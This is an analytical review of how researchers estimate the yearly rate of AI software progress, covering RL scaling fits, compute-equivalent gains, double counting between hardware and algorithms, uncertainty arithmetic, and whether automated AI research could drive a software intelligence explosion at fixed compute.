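*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the only yearly rate for gains after pretraining, which comes from a footnote in an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy. For 2018 to May 2024, Anthropic assumed that training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8, and post-training contributed a factor of 3, which multiply to about 35 a year. Anthropic cited references for the first two factors but called the third an "informal estimate".

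Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a new assessment of its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic had no metric for those improvements, so it set the second threshold in calendar time and did not rely on the threefold figure. The threefold figure also covers a period before reasoning models, so it would be weak evidence of the current rate even if it were well founded.

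### How gains from reinforcement learning change with scale

Khatri and colleagues carried out the first large study of how RL results depend on compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems with answers that a program can check. They measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems that they had held back, and fitted

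R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Some changes to the RL recipe mainly affect how quickly the model approaches the ceiling, while others move the ceiling. For example, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that outperform others with little compute fall behind as compute increases.

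A single compute-equivalent gain cannot describe a change in the ceiling. Suppose two recipes have these ceilings but share the same starting point and midpoint, with B equal to 1. The formula then gives a gain of

(0.61 − R) / (0.52 − R)

at pass rate R. That is 1.75 at a pass rate of 0.40, 5.5 at 0.50 and 19 at 0.515. At 0.52 the gain is undefined, because the older recipe never gets there.

These gains also apply only to RL compute. If RL takes 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, cutting it 5.5-fold reduces the combined total by only 3%. If the two stages take equal amounts, the same cut reduces the total 1.7-fold. Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, so their efficiency gains include gains from keeping chips busier, which does not reduce the number of FLOP.

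Predictions from the fitted curves have held over small increases in compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and correctly predicted its course to 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most runs end long before the plateau appears, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as such a curve. Its predictions were reliable up to twice the fitted compute in math, but less so in coding and planning. Researchers extrapolate pretraining loss much further, over several powers of ten.

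Gains from RL depend heavily on the pretrained model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that in work by Khatri and colleagues, a much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. That comparison leaves out the extra compute needed to pretrain the larger model. Forethought thinks RL gains probably grow with scale but finds no conclusive evidence. An experiment would have to control for the several training stages that come before RL, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how well RL's benefits carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

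Part of the recent improvement may be hard to repeat. R1-Zero's RL compute was 3.75% of pretraining compute, so it could grow only about 27-fold before the two were equal. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) raises the open questions of whether progress will slow once RL has caught up with the available compute, and whether RL mostly draws out abilities that the pretrained model already had, in which case the gains might soon run out.

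### Environments as data and as algorithms

An RL environment is a set of tasks and the software that lets a model work on them and grades the results. For a programming task, it might contain a faulty program, a computer to run it on, and tests. Ho counts spending on environments as spending on data, because developers buy or build them much as they buy text.

Even with a fixed collection of tasks, a better RL algorithm changes the training text, because the model learns from its own attempts. The grader also belongs to both categories, data and algorithms. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers trained a small model on a larger model's solutions to programming puzzles. The small model's success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.5% with unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when a program had first removed the wrong ones. That program filters data, but in RL a similar check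 would supply the reward, which is part of the algorithm.

Researchers could measure the contributions of algorithms and environments separately by training models with each combination of old and new algorithms and old and new environments. Khatri and colleagues compared algorithms on a fixed set of training problems, so their results cannot be used to estimate the contribution of better environments.

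### When a post-training gain multiplies a pretraining gain

Suppose that a better pretraining method has a gain of g. Suppose also that post-training improves a model with effective pretraining compute E as much as multiplying E by p(E) would. With actual compute C, the two together give a gain of

g × p(gC)

Multiplying the separate gains, both measured on the old method, gives g × p(C). This product equals the actual combined gain only if post-training helps the stronger pretrained model by the same factor as the weaker one. The formula also assumes that a model with better pretraining responds to post-training just as one with more compute would.

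Several other conditions apply:

- Both gains must use the same measure of performance. In one study of math and science questions, letting a fine-tuned model vote among its own answers multiplied the estimated gain by 1.2 on one benchmark and by about 700 on another.
- The two figures must not include the same improvement. Rates based on benchmark scores already contain some post-training.
- The compute for post-training must be small enough to ignore, or the analyst must add it to the total.

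Estimates of these gains can be unreliable. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues multiplied a gain of 30 from human demonstrations by a gain of 130 from RL on human preferences. The total, 3,900, is one of their largest figures. It implies that a model with 1.3 billion parameters would match an untuned one with about 5 trillion, but the largest model in the comparison had 175 billion. They call the measure overly optimistic because the training optimized for the same human ratings that the measure uses. In general, they suspect that the combined gain from techniques for the same task is much less than the product of their separate gains.

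The error can also go the other way, because some methods do nothing for a model that is too weak to use them. Khatri and colleagues' RL algorithm generates 16 answers to each problem and compares each one's reward with the group average. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right, but for a model that solves it one time in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a GPT-2-sized model. Small models also struggled to learn to use tools.

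Suppose reasoning training has no effect on a weak model, so its gain is 1. Better pretraining has a gain of 10 and makes the model strong enough for reasoning training to add another factor of 10, so the combined gain is 100. Testing each improvement separately on the old model would give 10 for pretraining and 1 for reasoning training, which multiply to 10. Removing each one separately from the new model would give 100 for pretraining and 10 for reasoning training, which multiply to 1,000. Ablations produce the same kind of overestimate when components depend on one another.

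A direct test would compare old and new pretraining methods, each with and without the same post-training, at several levels of compute. None of the three estimates in Ho's review comes from such a test.

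## Combining separate factors into one yearly rate

A forecaster who wants a single yearly rate can take one study's figure, average several, or multiply figures for different parts of training. Each option is risky because the published figures cover different periods, stages of training and measures of performance. Two of the figures are personal judgments that draw on many kinds of evidence. One comes from *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) by Eli Lifland, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. The other comes from Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI.

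| Source | Period | Stage of training | Yardstick | Factor a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image recognition | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.68 | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Up to 2022 | Image recognition | Performance on ImageNet | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | Loss on three old test sets | 2.83 | 1.5 to 64 |
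| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining, without better data | Loss, extrapolated from small models | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 (one slope varied by 25%) |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Pretraining | Ten easy benchmarks | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Up to 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Length of software tasks | 3 (in Ho's review); 3.5 (in the paper) | 2 to 40 (95%) |
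| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Score from 38 benchmarks | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, in Ho's review) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | Index of ten benchmarks | 16 (median); 20 (his guess) | 2 to 200 (80%, for the guess) |
| Anthropic | 2018–2024 | Post-training | Not stated | 3 | None |
| Amodei | 2025 | Not specified | Cost of training | 4 | None |
| Lifland | 2025 | All, without distillation | Judgment | 6.3 | None |
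| Ho | 2026 | All | Judgment | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho gives no calculation for his rough guess of a tenfold improvement per year. He is more confident that the improvement is severalfold per year, because the main approaches all show fast progress, although he thinks they have similar weaknesses.

The twelve rows are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Ho led two of the studies and advised Lifland, who also used one of those two. Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI. The intervals also cover different kinds of uncertainty. Patel and Han's narrow interval covers only random variation between training runs, while Ho's is meant to cover everything he is unsure about.

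Some of this uncertainty is lost when others cite the estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a rate of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. If this is Ho and colleagues' study of language models, the range is close to the preprint's 1.8 to 5.3 but much narrower than the published version's 1.5 to 64.

### Similar rates for different quantities

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that three estimates that seem to confirm one another describe different things. The estimates are Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8 months, Amodei's factor of 4 a year (a halving time of 6 months), and a factor of 3 a year (7.5 months) from *The Price of Progress* (2025).

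The last figure is about using models, not training them. Gundlach and other researchers found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When they looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition between sellers, and divided by the fall in hardware prices, a factor of about 3 a year remained.

Multiplying this 3 by a training gain of 3 would be a mistake, because both figures may include the same improvement. For example, a model that reaches the same score with half the parameters takes less compute both to train and to run. Amodei likewise writes that shifts in the training curve also shift the curve for using models.

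### The conditions for multiplying

Suppose that each of n improvements has a compute-equivalent gain, g₁ to gₙ, over the same old method. Their combined gain G satisfies

log G = log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log gₙ + interaction terms

With two improvements, the only interaction term is log G − log g₁ − log g₂. It is negative when the combined gain is less than the product of the separate gains, and positive when it is greater. In base-10 logarithms, Patel and Han's results are 1.08 for data, 0.57 for the recipe and −0.47 for the interaction. These add up to 1.18, which is a combined gain of about 15 times.

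A forecaster who multiplies the separate gains assumes that no improvement changes the effect of the others. Ten improvements have 45 pairwise interactions and 968 interactions among three or more, which are too many to check one by one, so it is easier to test the whole set together.

The product is correct under four conditions:

- Every gain has the same baseline.
- Every gain uses the same yardstick.
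- Researchers measured every gain at the same compute scale.
- The improvements do not interact.

The last condition is unnecessary when researchers test each improvement on top of all the earlier ones, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. The individual gains then multiply exactly to the total gain, although the size of each one depends on the order in which the improvements were added.

#### Different baselines

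Suppose that simple rules for filtering web pages give a gain of 2 over raw text, and the same rules plus a classifier give a gain of 6 over raw text. The combined gain is 6. Multiplying the two figures would give 12, which counts the rules twice. The classifier multiplies the rules' gain by 3, so the correct product is 2 × 3.

#### Different yardsticks

Lifland compared successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Over seven months, the compute needed for a given score fell at a rate of more than 10 times a year in math and coding, but 3 to 10 times a year on two tests of general and scientific knowledge. Rates based on loss were lower still, at about 2.5 to 2.8 times a year. If a forecaster multiplies a gain measured by math scores by a gain measured by loss, the product doesn't apply to either measure. Lifland relied mainly on general tests, gave math and coding a little weight, and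 estimated about 4 times a year before any adjustment. Giving coding most of the weight would have produced a higher estimate.

Measuring progress on a different task each year makes the problem worse. A commenter in an online debate about these rates compared this to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next, and ten times as many pears the year after. Neither the total harvest nor any single crop has grown a thousandfold. Similarly, AI developers might cut the compute needed for general knowledge tenfold one year, for math the next, and for programming the year after. Each yearly rate would be correct, but multiplying them would give a thousandfold saving that was not achieved on any task.

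The commenter thought this applied especially to data. A filter that helps this year's models may be useless for larger ones that need more text, and training material written for one benchmark stops mattering when people move on to the next. Another participant replied that most improvements people count, such as the Transformer, the Chinchilla allocation and probably reasoning training, keep helping as models grow, so their gains can accumulate over several years.

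Both points are right for some improvements, and the best check is to follow one test over a long period. Ho compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b on MMLU over five years and found a rate of 2 to 5 times a year, well below the rates Scher found over shorter periods. However, MMLU may miss abilities that developers worked on more recently.

#### Different compute scales

In a hypothetical example, a new architecture has a gain of 2 in small runs and 10 in large ones, while a new optimizer has a gain of 1.4 in small runs and 1.1 in large ones. Even if the two do not interact, their combined gain is 2.8 in small runs and 11 in large ones. A forecaster who multiplies the highest published gain for each gets 14, which is more than the combined gain at either scale.

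#### Interactions

Some improvements are useful only in combination. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that tasks written for reinforcement learning have no value until someone invents an algorithm that can learn from them. If the tasks alone give a gain of 1×, meaning no improvement, the algorithm alone also gives 1×, and the two together give 10×, then the whole gain is in the interaction term and there is no correct way to say how much of it came from data.

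Software can also interact with compute, because some software gains grow with the size of the training run. Lifland raised his estimate from 4 to 6.3 times a year to allow for this. He calls this a 33% adjustment, but a footnote shows that he applied the 33% on a logarithmic scale, multiplying 4 by its cube root. An ordinary 33% increase would give 5.3. He is highly uncertain about the size of the adjustment.

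He then combines the 6.3 figure with compute growth of 4.5 times a year and attributes 55% of progress to software, since log 6.3 is 55% of (log 6.3 + log 4.5). Part of that 55% would not have appeared without the extra compute, so it could just as well count as a benefit of scaling.

### How Gundlach and colleagues get a factor of 76

The small-scale total from Gundlach and colleagues, 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76, combines very different kinds of evidence.

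| Factor | Value | Evidence | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 7.9 | Their own experiment | Loss of 5.3, at about 10^15 FLOP |
| Mixture-of-experts designs | 2 | Upper estimate from several studies | Varies between studies |
| Better data | 3 | Differences between older web datasets | Benchmark scores, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP |
| Better tokenizers | 1.6 | One study of inefficient tokenizers | Cost of training |

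Only the changes that make up the factor of 7.9 were tested together. Nobody tested the other three factors with the 7.9 or with one another. The calculation also combines gains measured in different ways, and it combines a gain at 10^15 FLOP with one from runs at least 100,000 times larger.

The factor for tokenizers is especially doubtful. It comes from a finding that inefficient tokenization can raise training costs by 68%. Byrnes thinks this figure describes an unusually bad choice, which is using a tokenizer built from English text for many languages. He cites a comparison in which a recent tokenizer compressed text 0 to 15% better than the one OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. If better tokenizers save only that much compute, the product falls from 76 to between 47 and 55.

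These faults matter less for Gundlach and colleagues' argument that known improvements fall far short of 22,000 at small scale, because for that argument it is safer to estimate the gains too high than too low. The factors of 2 and 3 are upper estimates, the 1.6 is probably too high, and any overlap between the improvements would reduce the total further. The product would be too low only if the improvements strongly reinforced one another. But 76 is not a measured gain, and forecasters should not convert it to a yearly rate as though it were.

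### How Byrnes divides the falling cost of GPT-2

Byrnes works in the opposite direction, from a known total to its parts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote nanochat, a program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. He reports that training takes three hours on eight H100 chips and costs about $73. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000 in total. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, which is a factor of about 2.5 per year.

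Byrnes suggests that the 600 might break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Less expensive hardware | 6 | An Epoch AI trend of 30% more FLOP per dollar each year, continued for seven years |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | His own estimate, informed by Gundlach and colleagues' experiments |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better data | 8 | Guess |

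The first factor is a general trend, not a comparison of these two kinds of chip. Byrnes chose the other three to make the product match the total. Since hardware accounts for a factor of 6, the other three must multiply to 100, but so do 2, 2.5 and 20, or 10, 2.5 and 4. He presents the exercise only as a sanity check and says he did not examine the details. It shows that his view of progress is possible, but provides no evidence that data contributed more than algorithms.

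Karpathy's own figures support a simpler division. Chip-hours fell from 5,376 to 24, a factor of 224, and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to about $3, a factor of about 2.6. These two factors multiply to about 600. However, the 224 combines faster chips with better software, and the records of the two runs don't show how much each contributed.

Patel and Han's later experiment is a rough check on two of the guesses. Their separate gains for recipes and data multiply to 44, close to Byrnes's 5 × 8 = 40, but the gain from using both together was only about 15. With 15 in place of 40, the factor for optimizations would have to be 6.7 instead of 2.5 to keep the total at 600.

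This is a poor estimate of the gain from optimizations, because nanochat uses a different recipe, dataset and set of tests. One of Byrnes's readers also doubted that optimizations could explain so much, since TPUs were already efficient at the matrix multiplications that dominate training. But the example does show that if an analyst divides a fixed total among factors and ignores an overlap between two of them, the error ends up in the estimate for the factor that nobody measured.

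### Amodei's compute multipliers

Amodei defines a compute multiplier broadly, to include changes to the model's architecture and better ways to run it on existing chips. He writes that new generations of hardware have the same effect. His figures of 1.2, 2 or occasionally 10 times per innovation use this broad definition.

He bases his yearly rate on a different source, the 1.68 times a year that his former team published in 2020. He says the rate has probably risen a lot since then and that the old figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. He guesses that the current rate is about 4 times a year.

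That rate would not require many discoveries if the multipliers were independent. Two multipliers of 2 in a year would be enough, as would about eight of 1.2. A tenfold multiplier every three years would contribute a factor of 2.2 a year, and three or four multipliers of 1.2 each year would supply the rest.

It is unclear whether the factor of 4 includes better chips. Later in the essay, Amodei calls it the historical trend in the cost curve and applies it to the cost of training DeepSeek-V3. He expects a model as good as the leading American ones to cost 3 to 4 times less after about a year. DeepSeek-V3 is weaker than those models, he thinks by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, so a cost about 8 times lower would be normal. Multiplying these factors is sound because both concern the cost of training. But a fall in cost normally includes the effect of less expensive hardware. If hardware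 improves by 30% a year, software would account for a factor of only about 3.1.

#### The charge of double counting

Byrnes finds the figure hard to believe. A fourfold gain each year for seven years multiplies to about 16,000. Even allowing for slower progress in earlier years, he thinks Amodei must mean a factor of at least 3,000. Byrnes estimates that changes to the learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer, have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He allows that data and methods for handling long texts might account for some of the difference, but he suspects that much of it is improvement others have already counted as growth in compute.

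One of his examples is a company whose chip utilization falls when it expands its cluster and then recovers. In another, about precision, the company buys new chips that can do arithmetic with shorter numbers, and its engineers change the training process so that the model still learns well. The price of training falls by a factor of 1.3. The engineers might record this as an algorithmic gain, while an outsider, who sees only that the company now owns chips with more FLOP per dollar, might record it as a hardware gain. Multiplying the two gains would count the 1.3 twice.

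The error grows over time. Suppose spending on chips triples each year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations as the year before, so physical compute grows by a factor of 3.9. If Amodei's factor of 4 already includes the better chips, effective compute grows by 3 × 4 = 12 per year. Multiplying 3.9 by 4 counts the better chips twice and gives 15.6. After five years, the resulting forecast is 3.7 times the correct figure.

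Byrnes has never trained a language model, and he admits that it feels odd to lecture Amodei on the subject.

#### The replies

One reader collected published figures for the share of peak chip speed that large training runs achieved, in a comment written largely with an AI model.

| Training run | Year | Hardware | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | One V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | About 6,000 TPU v4 chips | 46% |
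| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | About 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | About 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | About 32,000 H100s | 39% |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest. This supports Byrnes's main point, although the reader meant it as a criticism because an early version of the post had allowed for a factor of up to 20 from optimizations. Engineers have had to work hard just to keep utilization steady as clusters grew, and an outsider who counts operations would record that work as more compute rather than better software. We can't tell from these figures whether Amodei includes such work in his 4.

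Other readers objected that Amodei was estimating the current rate, not an average over seven years. Byrnes considers this reading too charitable, partly because just three of the tenfold multipliers would combine to 1,000. He would also be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when there were presumably more easy improvements left to find. His critics answered that far more people now work on the problem, and that catch-up progress looks faster than it did a few years ago.

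The essay supports the critics. Amodei gives a yearly rate of 1.68 for the earlier period, says the rate has risen, and applies 4 to 2023 and 2024. If the rate had climbed steadily from 1.68 to 4 over seven years, the total gain would be about 800, well below 3,000. If learning algorithms contributed only a factor of 10, that would still leave a factor of 80 to explain.

Better data could account for part of the unexplained factor of 80. One reader assumed that compute multipliers obviously include data, since people use algorithms to filter datasets such as FineWeb-Edu. Byrnes doesn't think Amodei's wording suggests this. If the multipliers do include data, Byrnes's guess of 8 for the gain from data, based on the nanochat example, would reduce the unexplained factor to 10.

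The charge of double counting is therefore plausible but unproven, and only a list of the multipliers Amodei has in mind would settle it. Until then, forecasters can use the figure of 4 as an informed guess at how fast training costs fall at a leading company, but they should not multiply it by a separate figure for hardware.

### Gains that happen once and gains that recur

A one-off gain raises the average rate for the period in which it occurs, but not the rate in later years. If the compute needed for a task falls 100-fold in four years, the average improvement is 3.2-fold a year. If a factor of 10 came from correcting a mistake, the remaining improvement averages 1.8-fold a year, which is the better guess for the next four years.

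Many hardware optimizations have a limit. A company that uses 40% of its chips' peak speed can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Going from 16-bit to 1-bit numbers allows only four halvings. Byrnes guesses that optimization might speed up a careless first implementation by a factor of 20 and a more mature one by perhaps 3. Neither speedup can recur every few years on the same hardware.

The work does recur, because each new kind of chip and each larger cluster needs new optimizations. A reader noted that this makes it very hard to separate progress in hardware from progress in the software that runs on it. Engineers may find a 1.5-fold improvement every year while utilization stays at 40%, so multiplying their yearly gains would give a saving that doesn't appear in the company's total.

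Byrnes and another reader disagreed about whether distillation is a one-off gain. Byrnes believes it is the main reason that the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls by a factor of 3 a year. The other reader objected that the invention of distillation improved small models only once, and that each new small model should then improve only as much as the large model it learns from.

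Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distills an older frontier model into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distills a newer, better frontier model into one with 40 billion. The two distilled models might do equally well on benchmarks, so the cost of a given score keeps falling even though the distillation method hasn't changed.

The two positions are compatible. Distillation does produce a recurring gain, but that gain comes from improvements in the large models. If better training methods produced those improvements, a forecaster who multiplies a yearly gain for frontier models by a yearly gain from distillation counts those methods twice.

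### How uncertainty combines

A forecaster often has an interval for each factor and needs one for the product. Suppose that two factors each have a central value of 3 and an interval from 1.5 to 6. Each interval extends by a factor of 2 in both directions, so its half-width in natural logarithms is s = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the half-width for the product is

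s = √(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. With independent errors, ρ is 0 and s is 0.98, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in each direction.

| Correlation between the errors | Interval around the product of 9 |
|---|---|
| −1 | Exactly 9 |
| 0 | 3.4 to 24 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 30 |
| 1 | 2.3 to 36 |

Multiplying the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together gives the last row. This assumes that if one factor is too high, the other is too high by the same proportion.

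The errors in published rates are likely to be somewhat correlated. If two estimates use the same list of training compute, a mistake in the list affects both. Leaked test questions could also inflate both a pretraining gain and a post-training gain. Errors can also offset each other. In the nanochat example, the total is better known than its parts, so if the factor for data is too high, at least one of the others must be too low. Multiplying the parts as if their errors were independent would then make the total look less certain than it is.

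How two gains interact is also uncertain, but the interaction usually makes the combined gain smaller than their product. If the true combined gain is between a third of the product and the whole product, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.58 times the product, which lowers the central estimate from 9 to 5.2. If the other errors are independent, the interval becomes 1.7 to 16. Ignoring the interaction would make the estimate too high and too precise.

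Multiplying Ho and colleagues' 2.83 for pretraining by Anthropic's 3 for post-training, for example, gives a yearly rate of 8.5. This is close to Ho's guess of 10, but the match means little because the 3 is only an informal estimate and nobody has measured how the two gains interact.

The same arithmetic applies to successive years. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 extends by a factor of 5 on either side of 10. If each year's rate were an independent draw from that range, three years of progress would give a factor between about 60 and 16,000. If the rate is constant but unknown, the range is 8 to 125,000. The wider range is closer to the truth, because most of the uncertainty is about how to measure the underlying rate, and an error in that measurement would probably persist from year to year.

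## What the estimates imply when compute is held fixed

Most measured rates of software progress come from years in which developers were also increasing their training compute. If compute stopped growing, because of a law or a shortage of chips, software would be the main remaining source of progress. Some researchers think this could be enough for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better AI systems, which then do the research faster, all on a fixed stock of chips. Whether this could happen depends partly on how much of the past software progress required growing compute.

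### Progress at a constant 10^18 FLOP

Forethought used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to compare growing compute budgets with a fixed one. The compute-equivalent gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400 along the historical path of growing budgets, but only 155 for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout.

A 21,400-fold gain over eight years is 14.4 doublings, or one about every 7 months, which is a factor of 3.5 per year. A 155-fold gain over the same period is 7.3 doublings, or one about every 13 months, which is a factor of 1.9 per year.

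The length of the period affects both rates but not the ratio between them. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI gives a rate of 2.23 times a year for a similar total, which implies a period of about 12 years instead of eight. Both doubling times would then be about 50% longer, but progress at constant compute would still be half as fast.

Later versions of the paper changed the inputs. The latest puts the total gain at 3,360-fold for a 2023 compute budget, and its fitted lines imply a gain of roughly 160-fold at 10^18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, progress at constant compute is a little over 60% as fast as progress at the frontier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the same research for gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier, which makes small-scale progress 44% as fast on the same logarithmic scale. "About half" is a fair summary of these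 figures, but they cover only pretraining loss.

The 13-month doubling time would be a poor forecast if compute were frozen today. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which developers can't repeat. In the latest version, the other changes to the model recipe give a gain of about 2.6-fold over eight years, or one doubling every 70 months. To sustain even the 13-month rate, researchers would need another invention as important as the Transformer, or large gains from data and post-training.

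### Returns to software research

Researchers describe the strength of the feedback loop with r, the returns to software research. Doubling all the research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, their speed is proportional to software efficiency, and the first doubling of total effort takes 12 months.

- If r is 1, efficiency doubles. The next doubling takes twice as much work at twice the speed, so it also takes 12 months.
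- If r is 2, efficiency quadruples. The next doubling takes 6 months and the one after that takes 3.
- If r is 0.5, efficiency rises 1.4-fold. The next doubling takes 17 months and the one after that takes 24.

Progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. According to Ho, some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates:

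r = ln(yearly factor for efficiency) / ln(yearly factor for research effort)

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses threefold annual growth for both efficiency and research effort. The efficiency figure is Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. The research effort figure is based on estimates that, each year, staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Because the two growth rates are equal, r equals 1, which is the threshold.

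Ho now believes that efficiency improves about tenfold a year. With research growth unchanged, r rises by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, to about 2.1. (He writes that the correction should raise estimates "several-fold", but the formula gives only a doubling.)

However, it may be wrong to assume the same growth rate for research effort. Ho's figure describes recent progress, which he thinks may have sped up as post-training grew, and research effort may have started growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort grew fivefold a year, a tenfold efficiency gain would imply an r of only 1.4.

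### If growing compute supplied part of the gain

The formula treats all software progress as the result of research. If half of that progress, on a logarithmic scale, appeared only because training runs were getting larger, r should be half the value the formula gives.

| Measured efficiency gain a year | r if research supplied all of it | r if research supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
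| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

These values assume that research effort triples each year. The two corrections almost cancel, because raising the estimated improvement from 3 to 10 times a year doubles r, and removing the effect of growing compute halves it. Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year covers values of r from 0.3 to 3.6, so current measurements are too imprecise to determine whether an explosion is possible.

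The halving is also uncertain because it comes from experiments on pretraining loss, while the factor of 10 includes gains from better data and post-training. Nobody has measured how much those gains depend on training compute. Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before he examined the evidence, but he still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year.

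### Compute as a bottleneck

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses two simple formulas to show what is at stake. Write Q for capability, A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. The usual assumption is

Q = A × T

so better algorithms always help. In an extreme version of scale dependence,

Q = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, increasing A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Increasing A further has no effect until T grows. Even a very capable automated researcher would soon reach this limit.

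A fixed stock of chips also limits research. By one estimate the paper cites, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If there were more AI researchers, they would have to share the same chips. They could run smaller experiments, but Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Economists have tried to estimate how well extra research labor can replace experimental compute, but their results are inconclusive.

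One of the two main replies is that researchers may have found so many scale-dependent methods because budgets were growing. They had little reason to look for methods that work best at a fixed budget, and they could not have tested methods that need far more compute than they had. If compute stopped growing, they would have a strong incentive to get more out of runs of the same size, as university groups already do to some extent.

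The other reply concerns undiscovered methods. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new pool of algorithms worth finding. Earlier pools would then be a poor guide to later ones, so progress at a fixed budget of 10^32 FLOP might be much faster than at 10^27. This widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions. Ho doubts that large gains at today's scale are easy to find, since human researchers would probably have found them already, but he concedes that a huge number of capable AI researchers might do better.

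Uneven progress could also end an acceleration early. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 to 55, and no further improvement can bring it below 50. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

### Whether data would run out

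Better data might avoid the compute bottleneck. Ho suggests that AI systems could perhaps cause an intelligence explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments. But data can be a bottleneck too, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether that bottleneck would stop the acceleration.

According to the analysis, a shortage of data is not a serious obstacle, because software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. The analysis gives more weight to two other problems.

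The first is data quality. Developers have improved their data largely by drawing on what people already know, for example by filtering out poor text or paying experts for demonstrations. Once AI systems surpass the best human experts, they will have to create better examples themselves. They might do this by thinking for a long time about each one, which uses scarce compute.

The second is coverage in the training data. Current models understand the Transformer well because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist. An AI that matches human researchers on today's methods could therefore fall behind them when working with its own inventions. It could write new training material, but today's models need far more examples than people do to learn a new concept.

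Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion by at most a factor of about 2, but still expects it to accelerate. For example, if successive steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each step is still half as long as the one before.

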